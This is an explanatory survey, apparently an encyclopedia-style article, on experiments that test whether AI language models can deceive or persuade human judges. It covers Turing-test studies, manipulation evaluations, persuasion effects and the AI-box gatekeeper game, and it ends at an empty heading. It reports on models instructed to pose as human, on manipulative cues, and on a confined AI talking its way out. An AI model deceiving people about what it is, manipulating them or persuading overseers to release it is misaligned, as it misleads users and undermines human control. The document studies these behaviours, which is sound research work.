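# Testing whether AI can deceive or persuade human judges and gatekeepers

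## What it means to deceive, persuade or win over a judge

Tests of machine deception and persuasion put an AI system in conversation with a person and record what that person then believes or does. The person may be a judge, who decides whether the other party is human, or a gatekeeper, who can grant or refuse something the machine is trying to obtain. Nearly all recent tests use language models, which are AI systems that produce text in reply to text. The tests descend from two older ideas, a parlour game from 1950 and a story about a confined machine that talks its way out.

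Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game for three players who exchange typed messages. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and questions both to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help the interrogator answer correctly. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version researchers usually run today, known as the Turing test or imitation test, the interrogator questions two witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to come across as the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave interrogators five minutes with both witnesses at once, on a split screen, before asking for a verdict.

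In the other idea, builders who do not yet trust a machine run it on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to a gatekeeper who can let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, turned this into a role-played game in 2002, with one person playing the AI and another the gatekeeper. His rules count a release only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily chooses it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. In this scenario the gatekeeper knows from the start that the other party is a machine, so the machine is not trying to pass as human.

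### Three outcomes

A machine can give a person a false belief about who is speaking, change the person's opinion, or get the person to grant a request. Discussions of the subject often confuse these three kinds of success, but each can happen without the others.

Suppose Maria spends an evening on a local forum arguing about a planned bypass with a language model that she takes for a neighbour. Afterwards, she opposes the road as strongly as she did before. The model has deceived her about what it is without changing her mind about the bypass.

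Tom asks a clearly labelled chatbot the same question, and its figures on lorry traffic persuade him to support the road. He knows that he is talking to a chatbot. When it suggests that he write to the council, he doesn't bother.

A hotel clerk believes that room numbers should stay confidential. An automated assistant calls, says that it is automated, and asks repeatedly for a guest's room number. The clerk finally gives it out to end the call, though her opinion of the rule has not changed.

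In two experiments, labelling a message or chatbot as AI made little difference to how much it persuaded people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some participants discussed a policy with a chatbot labelled as AI, while others used the same chatbot without the label. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 0 to 100 scale with the label and by 12.6 without it, and 97.8% of the labelled group could recall the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Whether the label named an AI or a human as the author made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. Disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion in the chatbot experiment. Being mistaken about a speaker's aims may therefore matter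 more than being mistaken about whether the speaker is an AI.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Instructing the model to supply information made it better at changing attitudes but not at collecting signatures. An experimenter who measures only opinions therefore cannot infer how many people would have signed, paid or unlocked a door.

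### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives a nested set of definitions, of which persuasion is the broadest. Persuasion covers any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and it can be honest. In rational persuasion, the speaker supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about the goal, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's own scrutiny. A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug, hoping that he will take it, is persuading him.

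Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The manipulator may exploit biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresent the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. As El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, someone can play on another person's emotions without making that person believe anything untrue. Coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's choices, falls outside this classification.

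These definitions depend on the means of influence, not the result. An attempt at manipulation is still manipulation if it fails. Honest persuasion can also end badly, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of someone who accepts good reasons for serving a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing about the child's allergy.

Honest and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss, which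 counts against a popular version of the first approach that defines manipulation as hidden influence.

The disagreement affects what researchers count, so two studies that both report on "persuasion" may have measured different things. Akbulut and colleagues include appeals to guilt among their manipulative cues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, so a guilt trip that the target recognizes might not count. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents that influence one another, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as separate processes, so it does not count deception as a kind of persuasion.

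The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply to a language model, because people dispute whether one has beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids the dispute by adopting a definition under which an agent persuades if it operates as though the claim it promotes were true, and deceives if it does not. Researchers can test for this by changing the system's inputs and observing whether its behaviour changes. For example, a model might assure customers that a cheap battery is safe, but reject the same battery as a fire risk when a hospital asks it to choose one. That model does not operate as though its assurance were true. Deception in this sense does not require an outright lie. A machine that answers "are you human?" with "what do you think?" has asserted nothing false, but may still leave the interrogator with a false belief.

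A machine that passes as human in an imitation test has deceived the interrogator, so Jones and Bergen call the test an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive. A gatekeeper's decision to open the box is harder to classify, because the machine might have lied, appealed to the gatekeeper's pity, or made a good argument.

### Ability and inclination

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between how well a model's attempts at influence work, which they call efficacy, and how often the model makes them, which they call propensity. They measure efficacy by the change in people's beliefs and actions after a conversation with the model, compared with people who had no conversation with an AI. They measure propensity by the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. In their experiments, propensity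 did not consistently predict efficacy.

The distinction between capability and propensity applies well beyond manipulation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which would be less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks because of that low tendency rather than a lack of skill.

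They also argue that capabilities and propensities need different mathematics. In the standard model of a capability, more ability always raises the chance of success. With a propensity, too much or too little can lower the chance of success, so success rises and then falls as the propensity increases. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious system takes the certain $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Only a system between those extremes picks the best bet, the 50% chance of $30, even if all three can do the arithmetic.

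The instructions experimenters give a model determine what their test measures. Jones and Bergen instructed language models to convince an interrogator that they were human. Such a test produces a win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. A high win rate shows that a model can pass as a person when told to, but not whether it would pose as one unasked.

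Akbulut and colleagues partly closed this gap by running two versions of their experiment. In one, they told the model to use particular manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. In the other, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Any manipulation in the second version comes closer to showing an inclination to manipulate, though the model was still not acting on its own, because its operators had given it a covert goal.

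### How to read the experiments

If people who talk to a chatbot about a policy end up more favourable to it than people who don't, they may simply have liked the policy more to begin with. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* gives the example of people who own bookshelves, who may have different gums from people who don't. The two groups also differ in social and economic position, so the difference in their gums shouldn't be attributed to the bookshelves. Random assignment addresses this problem by letting chance decide who talks to the chatbot. Any differences between the groups before the conversation are then due to chance, including differences in characteristics that nobody thought to measure.

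Persuasion studies commonly report a percentage-point shift, which is the average change in agreement on a 0 to 100 scale, minus the average change in a control group that did not get the treatment being tested. If agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the chatbot and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the shift is 10 points. The result therefore depends on what the control group did instead. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards slanted towards one side, so the comparison shows what talking to a model adds to reading one-sided arguments. The same conversations might well have looked more persuasive if the control group had read nothing.

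Preregistration means filing hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers also disclose every later departure from the plan. Without such a record, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried twenty analyses and published the one that came out well.

The chance level is the score that guessing would produce, which is 50% when one of two witnesses is human. A machine that wins half its games has passed, in the sense that interrogators could not tell it from a person, but it would also win half if the interrogators paid no attention. To guard against this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Their interrogators picked the human over ELIZA well above chance, so they were not simply guessing.

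A confidence interval shows how much of a result might be due to luck. Schubert and colleagues explain that if researchers ran the same experiment many times, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals they calculated would contain the true value. A machine that wins 56 games out of 100 has an interval of roughly 46% to 66%, which includes 50%, so it may be no better than chance. With 560 wins out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 53% to 59%, so chance is a poor explanation.

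*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a real case with most of these parts. Participants had a £1 bonus to keep or give to charity, and they talked to either an AI or a professional fundraiser. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence more, than those who talked to a fundraiser. The researchers had preregistered this comparison. They measured actual donations, whereas many studies measure only opinions.

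A result of "no significant difference" needs more care, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* therefore reports an equivalence test, which shows how large an effect the data can rule out. The test ruled out any effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

Even in a well-designed study, paid volunteers are in a different position from ordinary members of the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that outside the laboratory, somebody first has to get the message to people, who may hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong.

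### The kinds of evidence

- Philosophical argument addresses what passing an imitation test would prove about a machine.
- Role-played games can show whether a person who is sure of refusing ever gives in. People play both parts, so the games measure no machine, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".
- Imitation experiments measure how often interrogators take a model for a person, under given instructions and within a given time.
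- How far does a conversation with an AI move opinions, and sometimes acts? Persuasion experiments answer this against a control group.
- Tests for manipulation ask how often a model resorts to manipulative means, and whether those means work.
- Cases from outside the laboratory can establish that something has happened to people who never signed up for a study. They rarely come with a comparison group, so how much the AI contributed is often a matter of judgement.

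## Turing's imitation game and what passing it would show

Turing opened his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately dropped it. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll would settle it, which he thought absurd. He therefore asked instead how well a machine could play a parlour game, a question he considered closely related and much clearer.

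### The game, the forecast and the jury

In the original game between a man and a woman, the man can lie freely. If the interrogator asks about hair, he might claim that his longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman's best strategy is to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the interrogator should ignore the other player, but this won't help her much, because the man can type the same thing.

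When Turing gave the man's part to a machine, he asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played, which implies a scoring rule. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, holds that a machine does well enough if it fools interrogators at least as often as the man does. If men fool 30 of every 100 interrogators, a machine that also fools 30 does as well as a human impostor, even though the other 70 catch it. Researchers today usually compare the machine's win rate with 50% instead.

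Turing was less clear about whom the machine should imitate. Taken literally, his paper describes a machine pretending to be a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* agrees with commentators who think he meant a human of either sex, because the rest of his paper and his other writings from those years fit that reading better.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make a computer play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questioning. The computer would need to store about 10^9 binary digits, some 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer. He was predicting the state of engineering around the year 2000, not setting a pass mark, though people often treat the remaining 30% as one. Reports that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had "passed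 the Turing test" when it fooled 33% of the judges at a 2014 competition relied on this misreading. Experimenters can change both the length of the questioning and the required success rate.

Two years later, in the radio broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing was more cautious. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He also replaced the single interrogator with a jury. Each jury would judge many times, sometimes facing a man and sometimes a machine, and the machine would pass if it fooled a considerable proportion of the jurors. Including real men would stop jurors from answering "machine" every time without thinking.

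### The objection from consciousness

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, no one could be sure that anyone else thinks. Turing wrote that people avoid this difficulty by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

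Turing noted that examiners already play a two-person version of the game in oral examinations, when they question a student to find out whether the student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a witness who wrote "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep giving answers like these.

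Turing's oral examination is good evidence that a witness understands sonnets, but weaker evidence that it has feelings. People have more than politeness to justify crediting one another with an inner life, because they share the same kind of body and brain. A machine that talks equally well lacks that justification. Turing acknowledged some mystery about consciousness but thought he could answer his own question without solving it.

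### Four readings of a pass

The most ambitious conclusion from a pass is that the machine is intelligent. Supporters argue that an interrogator may ask about almost anything, so a machine with one narrow skill will soon fail. Turing's sample questions call for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", a remark quoted with some sympathy in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007). Shieber, a computer scientist, traces the dispute over the test to two views of intelligence. A child can fake a cold, because a cold is a germ and the coughing is only a symptom, but nobody can fake fluency by chatting for an hour in perfect Italian, because talking like that is fluency. People who accept the test think intelligence resembles fluency, while people who reject it think something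 further has to be present inside.

On Proudfoot's less familiar reading of Turing, the interrogator's response partly determines whether a machine is intelligent, instead of being evidence for a fact inside the machine. Proudfoot draws on a 1948 report in which Turing described an experiment where a poor chess player tries to tell whether the opponent is another poor player or a set of written instructions that somebody is following by hand. Turing wrote in the report that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

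A pass may instead show that the machine is humanlike, which is different because some recognizably human traits have nothing to do with intelligence. Turing recognized that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a computer has to hide its accuracy. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. In their 2025 study, Jones and Bergen describe the test as a direct measure of humanlikeness and only an indirect measure of intelligence. Their experiment supports this view, since the same models did much better with a persona prompt (written instructions on what character to play and how that character types), even though the prompt did not make them more intelligent.

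Jones and Bergen also conclude that a model which passes can stand in for a person in a short conversation without the other party noticing. Dennett called such stand-ins "counterfeit people". Their conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. If customers can't tell the difference, a company can replace a clerk whatever is going on inside the model. But the conclusion applies only to conditions close to those of the test. Five minutes of chat with a stranger is poor evidence that a model could replace a colleague who has to remember last month's meetings.

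Finally, a pass may show that the machine can deceive, as Jones and Bergen also hold. This reading fits Turing's radio version of the test, in which the machine's pretence has to fool the jurors.

### Judges who are easily fooled

Most philosophical objections target the claim about intelligence. One starts from ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen used as a check on their interrogators. Its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, gave it a ranked list of key words and some stock replies. Typing "My father is afraid of everybody" produced something like "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?", because "father" ranked above "everybody". If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In the 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block concludes that a better but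 equally mindless program might fool almost anyone, and that whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its interrogators are. He adds that interrogators can make the opposite mistake and mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticized the design of Turing's experiment in 1995. They argued that a pass shows only that the judges failed to find a difference between the machine and the human, and the judges may not have looked hard enough. No number of passes could therefore prove that there is no difference.

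The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that fooling people who suspect nothing does not count as passing. The interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine, and the machine has to succeed over many games. Block himself grants that ELIZA rarely lasts long against someone who tries to find its limits. This is a fair reply to the example of the secretary. It doesn't fully answer Hayes and Ford, because the value of a pass still depends on who asked the questions and for how long, though that is also true of an oral examination.

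Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that the game is too narrow, because thinking covers many abilities and winning a game is only one of them. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The usual reply is that conversation draws on many abilities, including memory, arithmetic and knowledge of politics. That reply works well for long and searching interrogations. In five minutes of small talk, however, the interrogator may never ask for a sum or a sonnet, and a machine that can't produce either would then do just as well as one that can.

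### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules to write replies that the people outside find fluent, but understands neither the questions nor the replies. Searle argued that a computer running a program also only handles symbols by rule, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

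One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only part of the system. If the room also had sensors and a way to revise its own rules, it would be less obvious that nothing in it understood anything. Another reply concerns scale. The physicist Frank Tipler calculated that a person working through such a program by hand at conversational speed would need the output of 300 million large nuclear power stations. But Searle's argument would apply equally to a very slow room.

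The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's conclusion, that computers can't think, doesn't by itself show that the Turing test is flawed. The test gives wrong answers only if computers can pass it without thinking. That made the test easy to defend while no computer came close to passing. Language models have now passed a five-minute version, so anyone who accepts Searle's argument has to say that at least the short test produces false positives.

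### A machine with every answer stored

Block described a machine that would pass the test while plainly having no intelligence. Programmers store every conversation that two people could type within an hour, provided one side's contributions are sensible. To keep that side consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each further sentence from the interrogator, it does the same with conversations that begin with all the lines so far.

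Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it with someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The player looks brilliant until the audience learns the method. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so it cannot be defined by behaviour alone.

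An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. A keyboard with 30 symbols, enough for the alphabet, a space and three punctuation marks, allows 30^1000, or roughly 10^1477, different strings of 1,000 keystrokes. Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation is similar, at 10^1500. He started from about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for the hour.

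Nearly all of the 10^1477 strings are gibberish, and a table could cover those with a few replies expressing confusion. Shieber therefore counts only plausible texts, using an estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. Each extra character then doubles the number of plausible texts, so 1,000 characters allow about 2^1000, or 10^301. Shieber compares such numbers with the storage capacity of the universe. He first puts this capacity at no more than 10^200 bits, based on the smallest region of space that could hold one bit, and then cites a stricter physical limit of about 10^120 bits.

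Even at the generous figure of 10^200 entries, the table covers conversations of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. If the physicists' figure were too low by a factor of 10^1000, 800 words would still be enough to exhaust the table. In a later blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber cut the limit to a few seconds.

A five-minute typed test leaves less room to spare than Shieber's figures suggest, because an interrogator who types 40 words a minute needs three and a half minutes to produce 140 words. This hardly matters for real machines, which are far smaller than the universe. A language model whose files fill a terabyte holds 8 × 10^12 bits, enough by the same calculation for a complete table of conversations about 43 characters long. If a model of that size gets through five minutes of unrestricted questions,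 it is not looking up its answers in such a table.

Block expected the objection about size and answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would let the tapes fit inside a head, but Shieber answers that the stricter limit holds however finely matter divides. Shieber agrees with Block's main point, that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence.

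An experimenter, by contrast, has to explain a conversation that has just taken place, and can rule out any explanation that needs more storage than the universe contains. Block's machine would need that much, so it cannot explain a real pass, although his point about definitions still holds. Other unintelligent explanations remain possible. Block suggested that a modest store of conversations combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and rambles. Shieber claims to have answered only one argument against the test.

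*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's reasoning on different grounds, arguing that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, the example gives no reason to examine those processes.

### Passing as evidence

In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (Moor, 2001), the philosopher James Moor defends the test as inductive evidence of intelligence rather than a definition of it. A pass is good evidence, but later findings can overturn it. For example, everyone would withdraw the verdict if a hidden person turned out to have been operating the machine by remote control. On this view, a single lucky game is no great problem, since more games with better interrogators will expose it.

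Douglas Stalker objected to Moor in 1978 that the machine's behaviour can always be explained by the computational procedure it follows, without appealing to intelligence. Moor thought intelligence explained the behaviour at least as well. Shieber finds the exchange inconclusive because it is hard to say, without assuming the conclusion, whether "it is intelligent" is a better explanation than "it is looking up the answers". His calculation about storage is meant to settle which explanation is better.

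He also supplies the statistics that an inductive reading needs. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a black board land on a red patch of unknown size, the patch very probably covers more than half the board. In the same way, an interrogator can sample possible conversations and infer how a machine would do in the ones that nobody tried. If a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three-quarters of *k* random ones is below e^(−*k*/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

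Shieber's figures describe an ideal interrogator who samples conversations at random. Interrogators who ask only about things like where the witness lives and how the weekend went learn nothing about how it handles other kinds of conversation. Shieber makes a similar point about the "cooked demo", in which a questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. A pass in front of real interrogators therefore supports a narrower conclusion, limited to the kinds of conversation they actually had.

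Proudfoot objects to Moor for a different reason, arguing that if intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, there is no independent fact inside the machine that the evidence could establish. That may be right as a reading of Turing, but it has the awkward consequence that the same object could be intelligent to one person and not to another who had worked out its rules. Turing accepted this consequence in 1948.

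Machines have now passed Turing's test, and whether a pass still counts as evidence of intelligence depends on what else could explain it. In 1950 it was natural to suppose that a machine would need general intelligence to talk like a person. A language model can also acquire a human manner by learning from a vast quantity of human writing. On Moor's account, a pass is still some evidence of intelligence, but it is weaker evidence than Turing's readers would have expected. Jones and Bergen think no single test could settle whether a machine is intelligent, though they don't dismiss the result. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic or plan a project can test that directly.

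### Human lives and honest machines

Robert French argued in 1990 that the test is too hard, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. He thought a machine could not reproduce the associations people form over a lifetime of human experience without having lived such a life. An interrogator could test for these associations by asking whether "Flugblogs" is a good name for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" for a teddy bear, or whether a pen makes a better weapon than a grand piano makes a wheelbarrow. French also proposed measuring reaction times, since people recognize a word faster after seeing a related one. He concluded that the test detects only intelligence shaped by human culture.

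The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that anything with intelligence of that sort is still intelligent, so French has given no reason to distrust a pass. It adds that typed messages should hide reaction times, that people disagree about the invented names, and that machines might learn the associations as children do. The success of language models supports the last reply, because they have passed the short test with ordinary interrogators without having had a childhood or a human life. It doesn't refute French's idea that expert questioners could do better, since few interrogators would think of asking about Flugblogs.

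Another complaint is that the test rewards lying. A machine that refused on principle to pretend would fail when asked "Are you a machine?", however intelligent it was. Turing openly accepted deception. He wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and on the radio he allowed it "all sorts of tricks". The standard defence is that he treated passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so the honest machine's failure does not show that it lacks intelligence. This defence answers the logical objection, but engineers who used the test as a target would still be working to make machines better at pretending.

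### What a pass says about deception

Most of these objections are much weaker if the question is whether a machine can deceive people. Block's machine would deceive its interrogators perfectly despite having no intelligence. A person can be deceived whether or not anything in the Chinese room understands Chinese, and human gullibility is part of what the experimenter wants to measure. The role of lying in the test is a weakness in a measure of intelligence, but lying is the ability being studied here.

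The set-up also limits what a pass can show. The machine poses as human on instruction, and the interrogator has agreed to take part knowing that it may try to deceive them. An interrogator who is fooled ends up with a false belief, but nobody has broken their trust, so a pass can't show how a machine behaves towards someone who is relying on it to be honest.

Turing's game is in some ways harder for the machine than ordinary life. The interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and can compare it with a human who is trying to help. People who answer a stranger's message usually have neither advantage, so a machine that fools a forewarned interrogator should fool an unsuspecting person more easily. In other ways the game is easier for the machine. The interrogator loses nothing by being wrong and has to decide within minutes, whereas someone about to send money can stop, ring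 a friend or insist on meeting first.

An interrogator can also give a wrong verdict without holding a false belief. Suppose 100 interrogators are undecided and each tosses a coin. The machine wins about 50 games, and nobody believes anything false. Now suppose 50 are certain the machine is the human and the other 50 are certain it isn't. The win rate is the same, but 50 people have been deceived. Asking interrogators how confident they are would distinguish the two cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests letting them answer in probabilities.

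Turing's original scoring rule would also help, because it compares the machine with a human attempting a similar pretence. In the 1950 game, that human is a man posing as a woman. Without this comparison, an experimenter can measure how often a machine deceives people but can't tell whether it does so better than a person would.

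## Experiments in which people try to tell a model from a person

### A brief history, 1966 to 2024

The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, was the first regular contest for programs built to win an imitation game. It offered $25,000 for fooling half the judges in a three-player game and $100,000 for a harder test, but no program ever won either sum (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, *A Rigorous Turing Test*, 2025). A smaller prize went to the best entry each year. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) lists critics' complaints that the contest encouraged ELIZA-style gimmicks and relied on untrained judges making quick decisions.

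Eugene Goostman, the chatbot from the 2014 competition, played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language. A judge could attribute an odd sentence or a gap in knowledge to the boy's age or his English. According to *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), some critics thought the makers had chosen the character for this reason.

Jannai and colleagues at AI21 Labs ran a far larger test, an online game that over 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a language model, then guessed which it was. Players were right in 68% of games overall. They recognized humans 73% of the time and models 60% of the time. Players had little evidence to judge from, because messages were limited to 100 characters and each side usually sent four or five. Some players also pretended to be bots, which made the humans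 harder to recognize.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, first ran their experiments on a public website. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they tried many prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4. With the best prompt, interrogators judged the model human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. They judged ELIZA human in 22% of games and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, in 20%.

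In a later controlled experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each interrogator talked to a single witness for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. GPT-4 therefore passed if the standard is being judged human at least as often as chance would predict. But interrogators judged real people human significantly more often, in 67% of games, so they could still tell people from GPT-4 to some extent.

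### Why a second witness makes the test harder

In a two-party test, the interrogator can compare the witness only with a general idea of how people type, and doesn't know how many of the witnesses are human. About a quarter of the interrogators in the 2024 experiment met a real person, yet nearly half of all verdicts were "human". A tendency to answer "human" raises every machine's score, regardless of how well the machine imitates a person.

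Adding a second witness deals with both difficulties. The interrogator knows that exactly one of the two is human and can compare the machine's replies with a real person's. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, add that the two formats support different conclusions. Doing well in a two-party test shows that a model is easy to mistake for a person, whereas winning half its three-party games shows that interrogators cannot tell it from one. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, argues that both formats are valid but have different methodological consequences.

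Rahimov and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two formats. In a single two-minute chat, interrogators identified the model in 44% of games when it had a persona prompt and 68% when it had none. When they chatted with the model and a person side by side, they identified the model in 71% of games with the persona prompt and 93% without it.

Adding a second witness may not explain the whole improvement, because the researchers changed several things at once. The side-by-side games lasted five minutes and began with a quiz on the instructions, and both the interrogator and the human witness earned a bonus if the verdict was correct. Each figure also comes from only 29 to 41 games. But with a persona prompt, this very small model passed as human in more than half of its single-chat games, which suggests that a short two-party test is easy to pass.

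### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen released their first three-party results as a preprint in March 2025. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 includes a longer replication.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates, who earned course credit, and 158 paid workers on Prolific. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. In each round, the interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. Players could send one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that their speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. At the end, the interrogator picked the human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with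 a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

The machine witnesses were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each language model was told in a basic prompt that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included the rules, recent news and details that the human players would know, such as the pay for the study or the current psychology courses.

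Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with a persona prompt, which added instructions to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose the persona and models that had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The table gives each machine's win rate.

| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups | Games |
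|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

When GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Students were harder to fool than online workers, whichever machine they faced, possibly because they had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or current slang. Students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

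### How far the results are from chance

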